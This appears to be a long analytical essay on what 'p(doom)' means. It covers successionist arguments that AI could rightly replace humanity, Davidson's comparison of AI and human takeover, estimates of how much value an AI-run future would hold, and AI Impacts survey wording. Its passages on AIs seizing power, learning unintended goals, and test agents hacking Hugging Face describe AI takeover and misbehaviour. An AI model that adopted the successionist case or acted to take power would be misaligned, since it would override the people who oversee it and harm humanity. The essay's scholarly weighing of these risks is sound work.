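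That last reply has the odd consequence that people who count only extinction as doom could not use the term for a future in which a few thousand people lived on in a reserve while artificial beings occupied the rest of the planet.

The weakest part of Shiller's argument is his claim that replacement wouldn't harm us too much. His principle applies only when the harm to us is comparatively small. Someone who hopes for grandchildren, or who cares whether her language and her people's songs survive, would lose something very large. The shared human project that Robert Adams valued would pass to others or stop. A reader can therefore accept Shiller's assumptions about machines and his principle about future generations but still reject his conclusion because she thinks we would lose too much. Shiller would say that the artificial children could continue the project, which brings back the dispute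 about whether they are really our children.

He also grants that a sceptic could read the argument as a *reductio*, in which the absurd conclusion shows that at least one assumption is false. He suggests three assumptions that might be false: that we could create artificial minds and know that we had, that something else could replace what is valuable in us, and that we owe much to future generations. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt the first, but warns that doing so doesn't answer the moral question. A sceptic who relies on that doubt would have to reconsider if machines turned out to be conscious.

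### The torch and the bootloader

According to Vox, Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, asked the audience to suppose that nothing anywhere is rarer or worth more than consciousness. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. If AI could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? He thought it parochial to tie our moral hopes forever to human chromosomes, and the audience applauded loudly.

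Faggella asks the guests on his podcast series which futures beyond humanity would be preferable and which wouldn't, so he doesn't count every machine as "worthy". The effective accelerationists, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible, set a looser standard. Their founder, Guillaume Verdon, wrote that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In a passage that Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours futures in which matter captures and uses up more energy. Even if that is true, it only describes what tends to happen and doesn't show that those futures would be good.

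Samuel replies that nobody can measure value from a cosmic point of view, because value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This is a good answer to a claim that the universe wants us to step aside, but a weaker answer to Faggella's claim about experiences, because blissful successors would also be valuable to themselves.

A simpler problem is that Faggella's argument supports creating AI minds, but supports removing humans only if the two compete for something scarce. Resources are scarce on Shiller's island but not in Faggella's universe. If successors could reach four billion galaxies, giving humans an entire galaxy would use only one four-billionth of the total. The larger the future that successionists promise, the less they can gain by ending humanity. Successors might still crowd us out, but predicting that they will doesn't justify it.

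Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and then has nothing more to do, but he has judged that role differently at different times. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* quotes his August 2014 tweet hoping that we are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Alvy's *Superinteligencias futuras* (2015) records that he added that it was unfortunately becoming more likely that we are. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) quotes him as writing in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

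Mother Jones took the post to mean that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all", but the post doesn't say what happens to humans. According to the summary of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had already concluded from an interview that Musk would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent, but this is Mowshowitz's summary, and he also calls Musk an unreliable narrator. In December 2026 Musk said that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). It is unclear from these sources whether he would count the end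 of humanity as doom.

### Taking humanity's side

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Musk says this disagreement led him to set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, according to a December 2026 report in Vedomosti. The term likens a preference for humans to racism. Shiller makes a similar comparison, asking readers to set aside bias towards their own species as they would bias towards their own race or sex.

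But people can favour someone without thinking that others matter less. A mother who rescues her own child from a burning house before her neighbour's child doesn't believe the neighbour's child is worth less. Greaves leaves room for this. She says that replacement need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view, which she contrasts with a partial one that includes special concern for humans. A person could accept artificial beings as having equal moral worth and still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe for us.

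Favouring one's own kind also differs from racism, because a racist wrongs people who already exist and have claims on him, while people who decline to build their replacements don't take anything from anyone who exists. Shiller could answer that ruining the climate doesn't take anything from any particular future person either, and we still think it wrong. Defenders of partiality therefore have to make a stronger claim, that a future with our own descendants has a value for us that a happier future of other beings couldn't replace. Many parents would say this about their families, but it is less obviously true of a whole species, most of whose future members we will never meet.

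Partiality towards humans doesn't justify mistreating conscious AIs that already exist, just as a mother may not rob her neighbour's child to feed her own. And if every group may favour its own, engineers may favour the minds they have built, and those minds may favour each other. So partiality gives humans a reason to resist replacement without giving AIs a reason to stop replacing them. Giving them one would require rules that neither side could change alone.

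### Who would have to agree

Samuel reports that most people would probably find the symposium's ideas repugnant. Kulveit argues that because most humans want their children to inherit the future, succession would probably happen through force or trickery, neither of which would make it right. Shiller and Sutton don't defend force, and Sutton told Patel it was "a very important point" that people should change voluntarily. But if succession is inevitable, people can choose only how it happens, since it is hard to see how anyone could voluntarily accept something they had no power to refuse.

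Voluntary extinction also requires almost everybody to agree, and to keep agreeing. Suppose 99% of people chose to have no natural children, and the remaining 1% had enough for each generation to be one and a half times as large as the last. If their descendants did the same, the human population would return to today's size after about twelve generations, or some 360 years. Shiller wouldn't bar anyone from having children, so his proposal would probably lead to a smaller humanity living alongside artificial beings. Replacing humanity entirely would require somebody to pressure the remaining people to stop having children.

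Kulveit also says that people alive now have no right to make such a decision for all potential future humans, or against the wishes of their ancestors. This is less convincing. Potential humans can't consent to anything, and by the same reasoning we would have no right to decide against potential AIs. Our ancestors would also have objected to much of modern life. The refusal of people alive today, who can be asked, is a much stronger objection.

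His better argument is that nothing forces humanity to decide now, and a mistake could be irreversible. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and might then decide to hand over to something else. He accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then treating it as support for the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Someone could accept the modest claim and still give a very high p(doom) because she expects the successors we would actually get to be bad.

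### Whether the view spreads because it comforts

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. Most people who advance AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to see themselves as good. The thought that AI will make human work and achievement obsolete is sad even if nobody dies. Kulveit thinks people tend to adopt ideas that relieve such strain. If AI is humanity's rightful heir, engineers can see themselves as heroes and the loss as progress.

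As Kulveit acknowledges, this doesn't show that successionism is false, since people sometimes believe true things because they are comforting. A commenter on the essay objected that one shouldn't explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that somebody could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom. He offers examples and a mechanism but doesn't measure how often comfort persuaded anyone.

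If people who build AI would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them believe it is weak evidence for it. The same applies to the opposite view among people whose careers depend on AI being dangerous. Both views therefore have to be judged on their arguments, not on how many experts accept them.

### Replacement by posthumans

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to the label. Torres thinks that journalists who write only about AI successionists miss a larger group in Silicon Valley, people who want to replace humanity with posthuman versions of themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. Many of them strongly oppose being displaced by an AI built from scratch. On Torres's account, the two groups disagree about which kind of extinction is best.

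Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans would live alongside ordinary humans, from a "replacement view", on which they would take our place. They argue that coexistence is implausible because posthumans would see us as useless and a drain on resources. Their examples include Sam Altman, who has said that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, who has written about uploaded minds that might help humanity transcend its physical limits. But Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Even if posthumans would replace us, that wouldn't show that everyone who wants enhancement also wants extinction, because some of them may not expect that result.

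The Vox article isn't as narrow as Torres suggests, since it mentions that the guests included transhumanists, who want to upgrade humanity. Still, the objection matters for p(doom). Suppose that people enhance themselves over several centuries, each step by choice, until no *Homo sapiens* remains. No generation would have killed the one before it, and each might recognise its children as its own. Someone counting members of our species would call this extinction, though the people living through it might see it as growing up. The case would be different if only a select group made the transition, as one biologist at the symposium expected.

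### What a successionist's p(doom) can be

Maya gave class 2 a probability of 10%. Suppose she splits it into 4 percentage points for AIs killing everyone, 1 for people choosing to die out and 5 for people gradually changing into something else. The table also includes the 5% she gave to class 1, in which nothing of value follows.

| Route to replacement | Maya's forecast | No *Homo sapiens* left | Successors aren't our descendants | People killed | Replacement never counts |
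|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | 4% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| People choose to die out | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People gradually change | 5% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 1, nothing of value follows | 5% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **p(doom)** | | **15%** | **10%** | **9%** | **5%** |

The gaps between definitions grow when a forecaster thinks replacement is likely. Ines and Tom, who are fictional, both give 5% to class 1, 60% to class 2, 5% to class 3, 10% to class 4, 5% to class 5 and 15% to class 6. Tom counts only human extinction and reports 65%. Ines is a successionist who objects to an empty future, a seizure of power and wasted potential, so she counts classes 1, 3 and 5 and reports 15%. A newspaper might present her figure as reassuring, although she also thinks there is a 65% chance that no humans will be left.

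Sutton gave Patel no probability for a bad succession, so his p(doom) can't be worked out from what he said. In the *Economist* interview, Musk expected humans to lose meaningful control within about ten years, but put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10–20%. That estimate covers only extinction, so it doesn't show that he approves of the loss of control.

A successionist's p(doom) could also be high. In a tweet that Kulveit quotes, Faggella wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a bad ending for life on Earth. If Ines agreed, she would move the 15 points in class 6 to class 5, because she would see a future under human control as a waste of what was possible, and her p(doom) would double to 30%. If she also came to suspect that half of the successors in class 2 wouldn't be worthy, she would move 30 more points to class 1 and report 60%, while still expecting the same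 machines to run the world.

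## How much value a future run by AI would hold

Ines kept the same values but moved her last 30 points because she expected worse successors. Most verdicts on AI takeover or succession depend on predictions of this kind. The six outcome classes mainly describe who is alive and who is in charge. To judge a future run by AI, a person also has to predict whether the AIs will be conscious, what they will want, what they will do with the universe's resources and whether they will spare humans. Two people with the same values can reach opposite verdicts because they expect different kinds of AI. Only someone who counts every loss of human control as doom can reach a verdict without these predictions.

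### A ratio for comparing futures

One ratio can sum up these predictions:

r = value of an AI-run future ÷ value of a human-run future

The ratio r is the value of a future run by AIs divided by the value of one run by humans. Both values are averages over the many ways such a future could go, and an empty universe has a value of 0. If r is 1, AIs would do as well as humans. If r is 0.1, an AI takeover would destroy 90% of the value. If r is negative, AIs would make the universe worse than an empty one, for instance by filling it with suffering.

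Let r be the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a human-run one. If a takeover counts as doom when it destroys more than a fraction α of the value of a human-run future, then it counts when r is below 1 − α. Greaves's thresholds of 90% and 50% correspond to r = 0.1 and r = 0.5. Someone who estimates r at 0.25 would therefore call takeover doom under the 50% threshold but not under the 90% one.

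Greaves's own formula gives a slightly different line, because it compares a takeover with what humanity can expect now, and that already includes the danger of a takeover. If takeover has probability p and the only alternative is human rule, it is a catastrophe when

r < (1 − α)(1 − p) ÷ (1 − (1 − α)p)

With a 50% threshold and a 25% chance of takeover, a takeover counts as a catastrophe if the future run by AI would hold less than 0.43 of the value of a future without one. If the chance is 80%, the line drops to 0.17. Someone who thinks a takeover is likely already expects a poor future, so the takeover itself removes less expected value. Oddly, this means that the more likely people think a takeover is, the less often the formula counts it as a catastrophe.

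Someone who uses the best attainable future as the baseline also has to estimate how well humans would do. The table shows how high r must be for an AI-run future to reach Yudkowsky's 20% threshold.

| Human-run future, as a share of the best attainable | r needed for an AI-run future to reach 20% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.67 |
| 15% | 1.33 |

In the last row, human rule also falls below the threshold, and AIs would reach it only if they did a third better than humans.

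Few people would claim to know r, and how they handle their uncertainty can change their p(doom). Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to an empty universe, 25% to AI takeover and 70% to human rule. She thinks there is a 40% chance that r is 0.05, a 30% chance that it is 0.3 and a 30% chance that it is 1, so her average is 0.41. If she compares this average with the 90% threshold, takeover doesn't count as doom and her p(doom) is 5%. If she judges each possibility separately, takeover counts only when r is 0.05, which adds 40% of 25 points and makes her p(doom) 15%. Under the 50% threshold, the two methods give 30% and 22.5%. Judging each possibility separately makes more sense, because a takeover would produce one of the three values of r, not their average.

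### Replacement or an empty universe

If AI kills everyone, having successors might seem better than having none whenever r is above 0. Even a very low r could mean an enormous amount of value. On Bostrom's lower bound for biological humans, an r of 0.01 would be worth 10³² years of human life, a hundred trillion times as much as a billion people living on Earth for a billion years.

But if humanity died out, aliens might settle some of the galaxies within our reach, as one reader suggested in reply to Paul Christiano's 2018 post about which AIs would make good successors to humanity. An AI that spread everywhere and did nothing worthwhile would then be much worse than a nuclear war that ended humanity. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who works on preventing AI takeover, guessed in 2023 that aliens would achieve 50–90% of the value that humans would, and that AIs that had seized power would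 achieve 10–30%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a takeover would be worse than human extinction without a successor if aliens would otherwise settle more than about 29% of the galaxies (0.2 ÷ 0.7).

Another reader of Christiano's post was more worried about suffering. Many animals feel pain, probably because pain is a simple way of guiding behaviour. A superintelligence that needed huge numbers of worker minds might give them pain for the same reason, and if it were indifferent to suffering, it would have no reason not to. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is 0.2 and a 10% chance that it is −2. The average is 0.18 − 0.2 = −0.02, so an empty universe would be slightly better on average, even though AI successors would be better nine times out of ten.

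Whether the AIs spare humans has little effect on r. Greenblatt thought that a takeover probably wouldn't cause human extinction, and that a trillionth of future resources would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they wanted. Sparing us would take almost none of the AIs' resources and add almost nothing to the total value of the future, though it would matter more than anything else to the people concerned.

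### If one missing value ruins everything

Yudkowsky gives the best-known argument for a very low r in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He doesn't object to a strange future, and writes that if things go right, the future looks like a galactic civilisation of beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand.

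Yudkowsky imagined minds that had nearly all of our values but lacked one. A mind without our dislike of repetition might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery or friendship, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything or had any friends, would spend eternity deceiving itself. A third might make real discoveries but not care about experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. He was less sure that this last mind was possible, because consciousness still confused him.

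Yudkowsky's claim is about how the parts of value combine. Suppose value has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. If the total is their average, losing one component entirely lowers a perfect score by 10%. If the total is their product, losing one reduces it to zero, and a future that scored 0.9 on all ten would total only about 0.35. Yudkowsky writes that losing certain single components would destroy all value but losing others would not, which puts his view somewhere between an average and a product.

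He also argues that a superintelligence wouldn't correct itself, because by its own goals it would have made no mistake. He thinks human boredom is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible minds would explore only until they found a good option and then repeat it. Good things exist because somebody who values them makes them, so if nobody with our values has any power, we have no reason to expect the things we value.

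If small differences in values ruin a future, though, they should also ruin futures run by other people. Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that the theoretical arguments for fragility could easily apply to differences between humans. Someone who fully accepted them might think that a future shaped by her neighbour's values would be nearly worthless too. Human-run and AI-run futures would then both lose value, and r might not be small. For r to be low, differences between humans and AIs have to destroy much more value than differences among humans do. That may well be true, since humans share a biology and much of their culture, but it is a claim about particular minds, and arguments about the structure of value can't establish it.

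The fragility of value matters most when one set of goals controls everything. If many agents share power, or the most powerful one wants others to run their own lives, other agents can still pursue a value that one agent lacks.

### Christiano's guess of a quarter

In a 2018 post, Christiano rejected both the view that we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they do and the view that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He thought the first view came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. We could imagine AIs spreading through the universe and making their own strange art, or an automated PepsiCo spreading through it and maximising something like profit.

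Christiano separated two questions that people easily confuse. One is whether an AI can suffer or flourish, which affects how we should treat it. The other is whether it wants things worth wanting, which mostly determines what happens to the galaxies. A conscious automated PepsiCo might deserve kind treatment, but letting it control the future could still be terrible. Christiano also worried that companies would build AIs that were very good at winning sympathy. Our feelings about a charming AI are therefore poor evidence about r.

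He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor needs an r above 0.9. He guessed that unaligned AI in general would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, which makes r about 0.25. He added that more thought could change his estimate to 0% or to more than 90%, a range that includes nearly every proposed threshold.

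To argue that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, he described a plan he admitted was "completely insane". Scientists would simulate evolution on a computer until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then hand that civilisation our world. If such beings came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, it would be hard to say why we deserved the universe more. If every civilisation in the cosmos did this, they would all swap places, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. Ruthless civilisations could keep their own world and gain another, so he proposed handing ours only to beings who would have been willing to do the same.

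One reader objected that beings chosen for their kindness share our values in the way that matters, so the example shows only that good values needn't come from deliberate design. The objection is fair, but it depends partly on what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and the simulated beings wouldn't be trying to do that. He would still prefer aligned AI to a successor that is probably good, because people who keep control can think for longer before doing anything irreversible.

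### Barnett and Greenblatt on what AIs would do

Matthew Barnett has argued that r could be close to 1 or even higher. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he starts from total utilitarianism, on which only the amount of well-being matters, not whether AIs share human preferences.

Barnett thinks AIs are likely to be conscious. Octopuses and humans are both widely considered conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore have evolved more than once. Most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way. If AIs are conscious, even one with a silly goal could enjoy achieving it. Barnett sees no great moral difference between an AI's desire for a paperclip and a person's desire for a luxury watch. Since developers train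 AIs largely on human writing, he expects their values to roughly resemble ours even if alignment fails.

He also doubts that humans who kept control of AI would create much value by total utilitarian standards. Few people are total utilitarians, and he expects that they would mostly spend the proceeds on comfort for themselves and their families. Most people would rather preserve wild land than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral from a total utilitarian point of view, though clearly good for the people alive now.

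In the comments on Barnett's post, Greenblatt replied that most of the value in any future would come from minds deliberately trying to create it, and very little would be a by-product of economic activity. A small share of people who care could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose 10% of wealth belongs to people who want to create as many good lives as possible, and the other 90% to people who compete for status. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth and sell their computing power cheaply, so the 10% would end up with most of it. In that case, the average person's values would be a poor guide to the value of a human-run future.

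Greenblatt also thought that two minds could both try to create good experiences but disagree about which experiences are good. He guessed that, by his standards, the other mind's results could easily be worth 100 times less for the same amount of computing. A conscious, well-meaning AI civilisation that created happiness as it understood it would then have an r of 0.01.

Barnett replied that happiness counts equally whether a mind creates it for itself or for others, so selfish AIs could also produce much value. Greenblatt countered that selfish beings have little reason to create others, and that ten billion humans enjoying themselves would use the universe very inefficiently. Barnett said this supported his view, since a large population of unaligned AIs might have more well-being than a small population of very rich humans. Greenblatt doubted that AIs would want good experiences for themselves,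 because current training seems more likely to make them care about causing particular outcomes.

Rohin Shah, another participant, offered a toy model in which there are a million possible sets of values, all compatible with humanity's general moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humanity gives each of the thousand equal weight, so his values get 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds S sets of values, drawn at random from the million. The chance that his are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000 whatever S is, a thousandth of their weight under the aligned AI.

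Shah's numbers are arbitrary, and he presented the model only to show why someone who likes her values shouldn't want to draw new ones at random. If the million sets overlap heavily, an AI with different values could still do much of what he wanted, and r would be far higher. Barnett objected that each new human generation also draws new values, and that utilitarianism didn't really exist as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah answered that he shares much more background with future humans than with AIs. He thought some humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and he didn't expect the full explanation to apply to AIs.

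The two sides disagree less about ethics than their conclusions suggest. In his 2023 exchange with Greenblatt, Barnett roughly estimated what different futures would be worth by his own values, which give special weight to people alive today.

| When people build advanced AI | Aligned AI | Unaligned AI | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 100% | 15% | 0.15 |
| In 100 years | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |

Barnett's 0.15 falls within Greenblatt's range of 10–30%, although Barnett hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. His r more than triples over the century, partly because the human-run future loses half its value. By then the people, relationships and communities he cares about would mostly be gone, so an AI takeover would destroy less. Greenblatt cares mainly about how well someone uses the universe in the long run, so he wouldn't have this reason to change his estimate.

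### Rule by a few people

All these estimates compare a future run by AI with a human-run one in which power is shared widely enough for thoughtful people to have influence. But AI could also help one person or a small group seize the world. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough note published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that this would be worse than a takeover by AI.

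Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness they can get away with, whereas developers can watch an AI constantly during training and reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson found the AI models of early 2025 nicer and more patient than most people. A person willing to conquer the world would probably be much worse than the average person, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI.

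An AI that takes over would also differ from the average AI. Suppose 90% of the AIs that people might build have good values, with an r of 0.8, and 10% have alien values, with an r of 0.05. Suppose also that alien AIs seize power half the time. If good AIs seize power only 1% of the time, about 85% of takeovers are by alien AIs, and the average r after a takeover is 0.16. If good AIs seize power 20% of the time, perhaps because they care more about good results than about following rules, only 22% of takeovers are by alien AIs, and the average r is 0.64. Davidson thinks reality is closer to the second case. He argues that seizing power depends mostly on whether an AI respects the law and accepts correction, and only somewhat on its long-term goals, though he concedes that a takeover would still be some evidence that the AI's goals were bad.

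He is also cautious about assuming that future AIs will behave like early 2025 models. Developers increasingly train AIs on automated tasks that reward them for finishing work. An AI whose strongest drives were to write tidy code and use resources efficiently might waste most of the future. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, one participant thought his argument would hold for AIs that mostly learned from human text with a little training in good behaviour, but didn't expect developers to stop there. Others pointed out that AIs often learn unintended goals in training. One system that researchers had trained to recognise tumours learned to look for rulers instead.

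Participants also disagreed about extinction. One argued that almost nobody wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want, such as love or obedience, involves other people. Another replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that a modern Hitler who could replace people with machines might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first answered that even then survivors could one day recover, which extinction rules out. The chance of recovery is a strong reason to prefer the human dictator if recovery seems likely, but a weak one if AI would let him make his rule permanent.

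The comparison affects which precautions look worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard puts powerful AI under one leader's command, which cuts the chance of AI takeover from 20% to 10% but raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 5% to 15%. If r is 0.2, the lower chance of takeover adds 8 points of expected value. If life under the dictator holds 0.3 of the value of a widely shared human future, the higher chance of dictatorship subtracts 7 points, so the safeguard is barely worth having. If it holds only 0.1, the loss is 9 points and the safeguard does more harm than good. A p(doom) that counted only AI takeover would fall by 10 points in both cases.

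### What evidence about AIs could settle

Research on whether AIs are conscious would narrow the range of r less than one might hope. For someone who thinks only conscious beings matter, proof that no AI could be conscious would bring r close to 0, leaving only the value of any humans the AIs spared. If the AIs were proved conscious, r could still be almost anything, since they might be miserable, content but wasteful, or better off than we are. Someone who cares about satisfying preferences might not need proof of consciousness to value the AIs' future. Whether AIs are conscious also matters for how we should treat them. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes the mistreatment of AIs that deserve moral consideration as a danger alongside unaligned AIs that threaten humanity.

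Experiments on how AIs behave also leave r very uncertain. A commenter on an early version of Davidson's note, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, collected several experiments in which language models played cooperation games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In a game about giving to others over many generations of players, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably built cooperative communities, while groups of GPT-4o ended up refusing to help each other.

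These models are now old, and the commenter noted that they had nothing to lose, since no money was at stake and they couldn't have spent any. The results also differed sharply between models that developers had trained in broadly similar ways. Some newer evidence is also discouraging, such as OpenAI's test agents hacking into Hugging Face in July 2026. But neither sharing fairly in a game nor breaking into a company's servers during a test is more than weak evidence of what an AI would do with a galaxy.

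## What survey questions about AI catastrophe measure

Survey questions about AI catastrophe differ in how much they leave respondents to judge which outcomes count. A question about human extinction leaves almost no room for this judgement, while one about "extremely bad" outcomes requires respondents to decide for themselves which outcomes are that bad.

### The questions AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts, a research project headed by Katja Grace, runs the best-known series of surveys on the subject. It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Another 1,580 answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the 2023 questions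 matched those of 2016 and 2022, which makes the years easier to compare.

Four of the questions concern catastrophe. AI Impacts describes one as a question about the overall value of the future and the other three as questions about extinction.

The overall-value question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the project's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divide 100 points among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

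Respondents answer each extinction question with a single probability. In the general version, they estimate the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant narrows the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Another keeps the general cause and adds a 100-year limit.

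| Phrase | Fact or verdict |
|---|---|
| "extremely bad" | Verdict |
| "human extinction" | Fact |
| "permanent" | Fact, though nobody could confirm it for a very long time |
| "similarly … severe" | Either, depending on how the respondent reads it |
| "disempowerment of the human species" | Mostly fact, though respondents must decide how much power people have to lose |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Fact about the cause |
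| "within the next 100 years" | Fact |

Extinction is only an example of an "extremely bad" effect, so one respondent might also include a worldwide dictatorship, and another a century of mass unemployment. Because the question is about effects on humanity, someone who would welcome AI successors should probably still count a violent replacement as extremely bad, even if she thinks the universe would gain from it. Nobody knows whether all successionists answer that way.

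"Similarly severe" is harder to classify. A respondent might take it to mean that people lose about as much power as they would by going extinct. Maya would then include every future in which humans lose control, even the comfortable handover, and answer 50%. If she instead took it to mean that the loss is about as bad as extinction, she would exclude the handover and answer 15%, or 25% if she thought life as an AI's pet was as bad as death.

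The researchers who ran the 2023 survey seem to have had the second meaning in mind, since their abstract refers to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest results, similarly describes a loss of power as catastrophic as extinction. But respondents had to interpret the question from its wording alone.

### What the researchers answered

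In 2016, the median probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" effects was 5%, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The medians for the five possible effects in the question were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which add up to 80%. Each median is the middle answer to a separate part of the question, so together they don't describe any one person's forecast. The median for "extremely bad" was still 5% in 2022.

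The general extinction question produced a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023, from 1,321 answers. News stories still quote the 5%, but the current figures, from December 2024, are a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio also gives results for all three extinction wordings combined. Across 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, according to a chart that Hanania discusses in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

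The mean is well above the median because a minority of respondents give very high figures. For example, answers of 0%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 55% have a median of 10% and a mean of 18.2%. If the highest answer were 95% instead of 55%, the mean would rise to 26.2% and the median would stay at 10%.

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 overstates how much the answers changed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in 2023 between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of more than 10% on the extinction questions, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from slightly under half to slightly over half. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and that rise could reflect a change in who replied, what they expected or which kinds of disempowerment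 they considered severe.

In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, down from 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the survey's estimates of risk would be too high. To reduce this problem, AI Impacts left the topic out of its invitation, according to its *FAQ*, but respondents could still quit once they saw the questions. Portfolio adds that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

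Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarmism. It also described headlines from early January 2024, which all claimed that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. These headlines left out disempowerment. A respondent who thought extinction was impossible and permanent loss of control was 5% likely could have given the same answer as one who put the whole 5% on extinction.

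### When a narrower question gets a higher answer

AI Impacts added the extinction questions to find out how much of the probability respondents gave to "extremely bad" effects came from extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rather than milder outcomes. If everyone regarded extinction and severe disempowerment as extremely bad, these outcomes should have received no more probability than the whole "extremely bad" category. But in 2023, only 38% of respondents gave that category at least a 10% chance, while 41–51% gave more than 10% on the extinction questions.

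A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a LessWrong post, suggested that the answers to the survey's various wordings would be consistent if some respondents thought severe disempowerment was good. The commenter then realised that they had compared the wrong questions, and that a 100-year limit explained some of the difference they had noticed. They still thought it far-fetched that much of the risk lay more than a century away.

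The question format may also affect answers. Someone who has to divide 100 points among five effects may put a few in each, then give a larger figure when asked about a single frightening outcome. People also answer purely factual questions inconsistently, even when the events sound almost the same. In the latest survey, researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Different answers to two wordings are therefore not enough to show that respondents disagree about values.

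AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios over the next thirty years deserve. In the latest survey, 83% of respondents thought AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. Concern depends on how likely a scenario is as well as how bad it would be, and perhaps on whether anybody is already dealing with it, so these figures don't show that respondents considered false information worse than losing control of AI. Someone could give a catastrophe a 10% chance, consider it the worst thing that could happen, and still worry more about something she expects next year.

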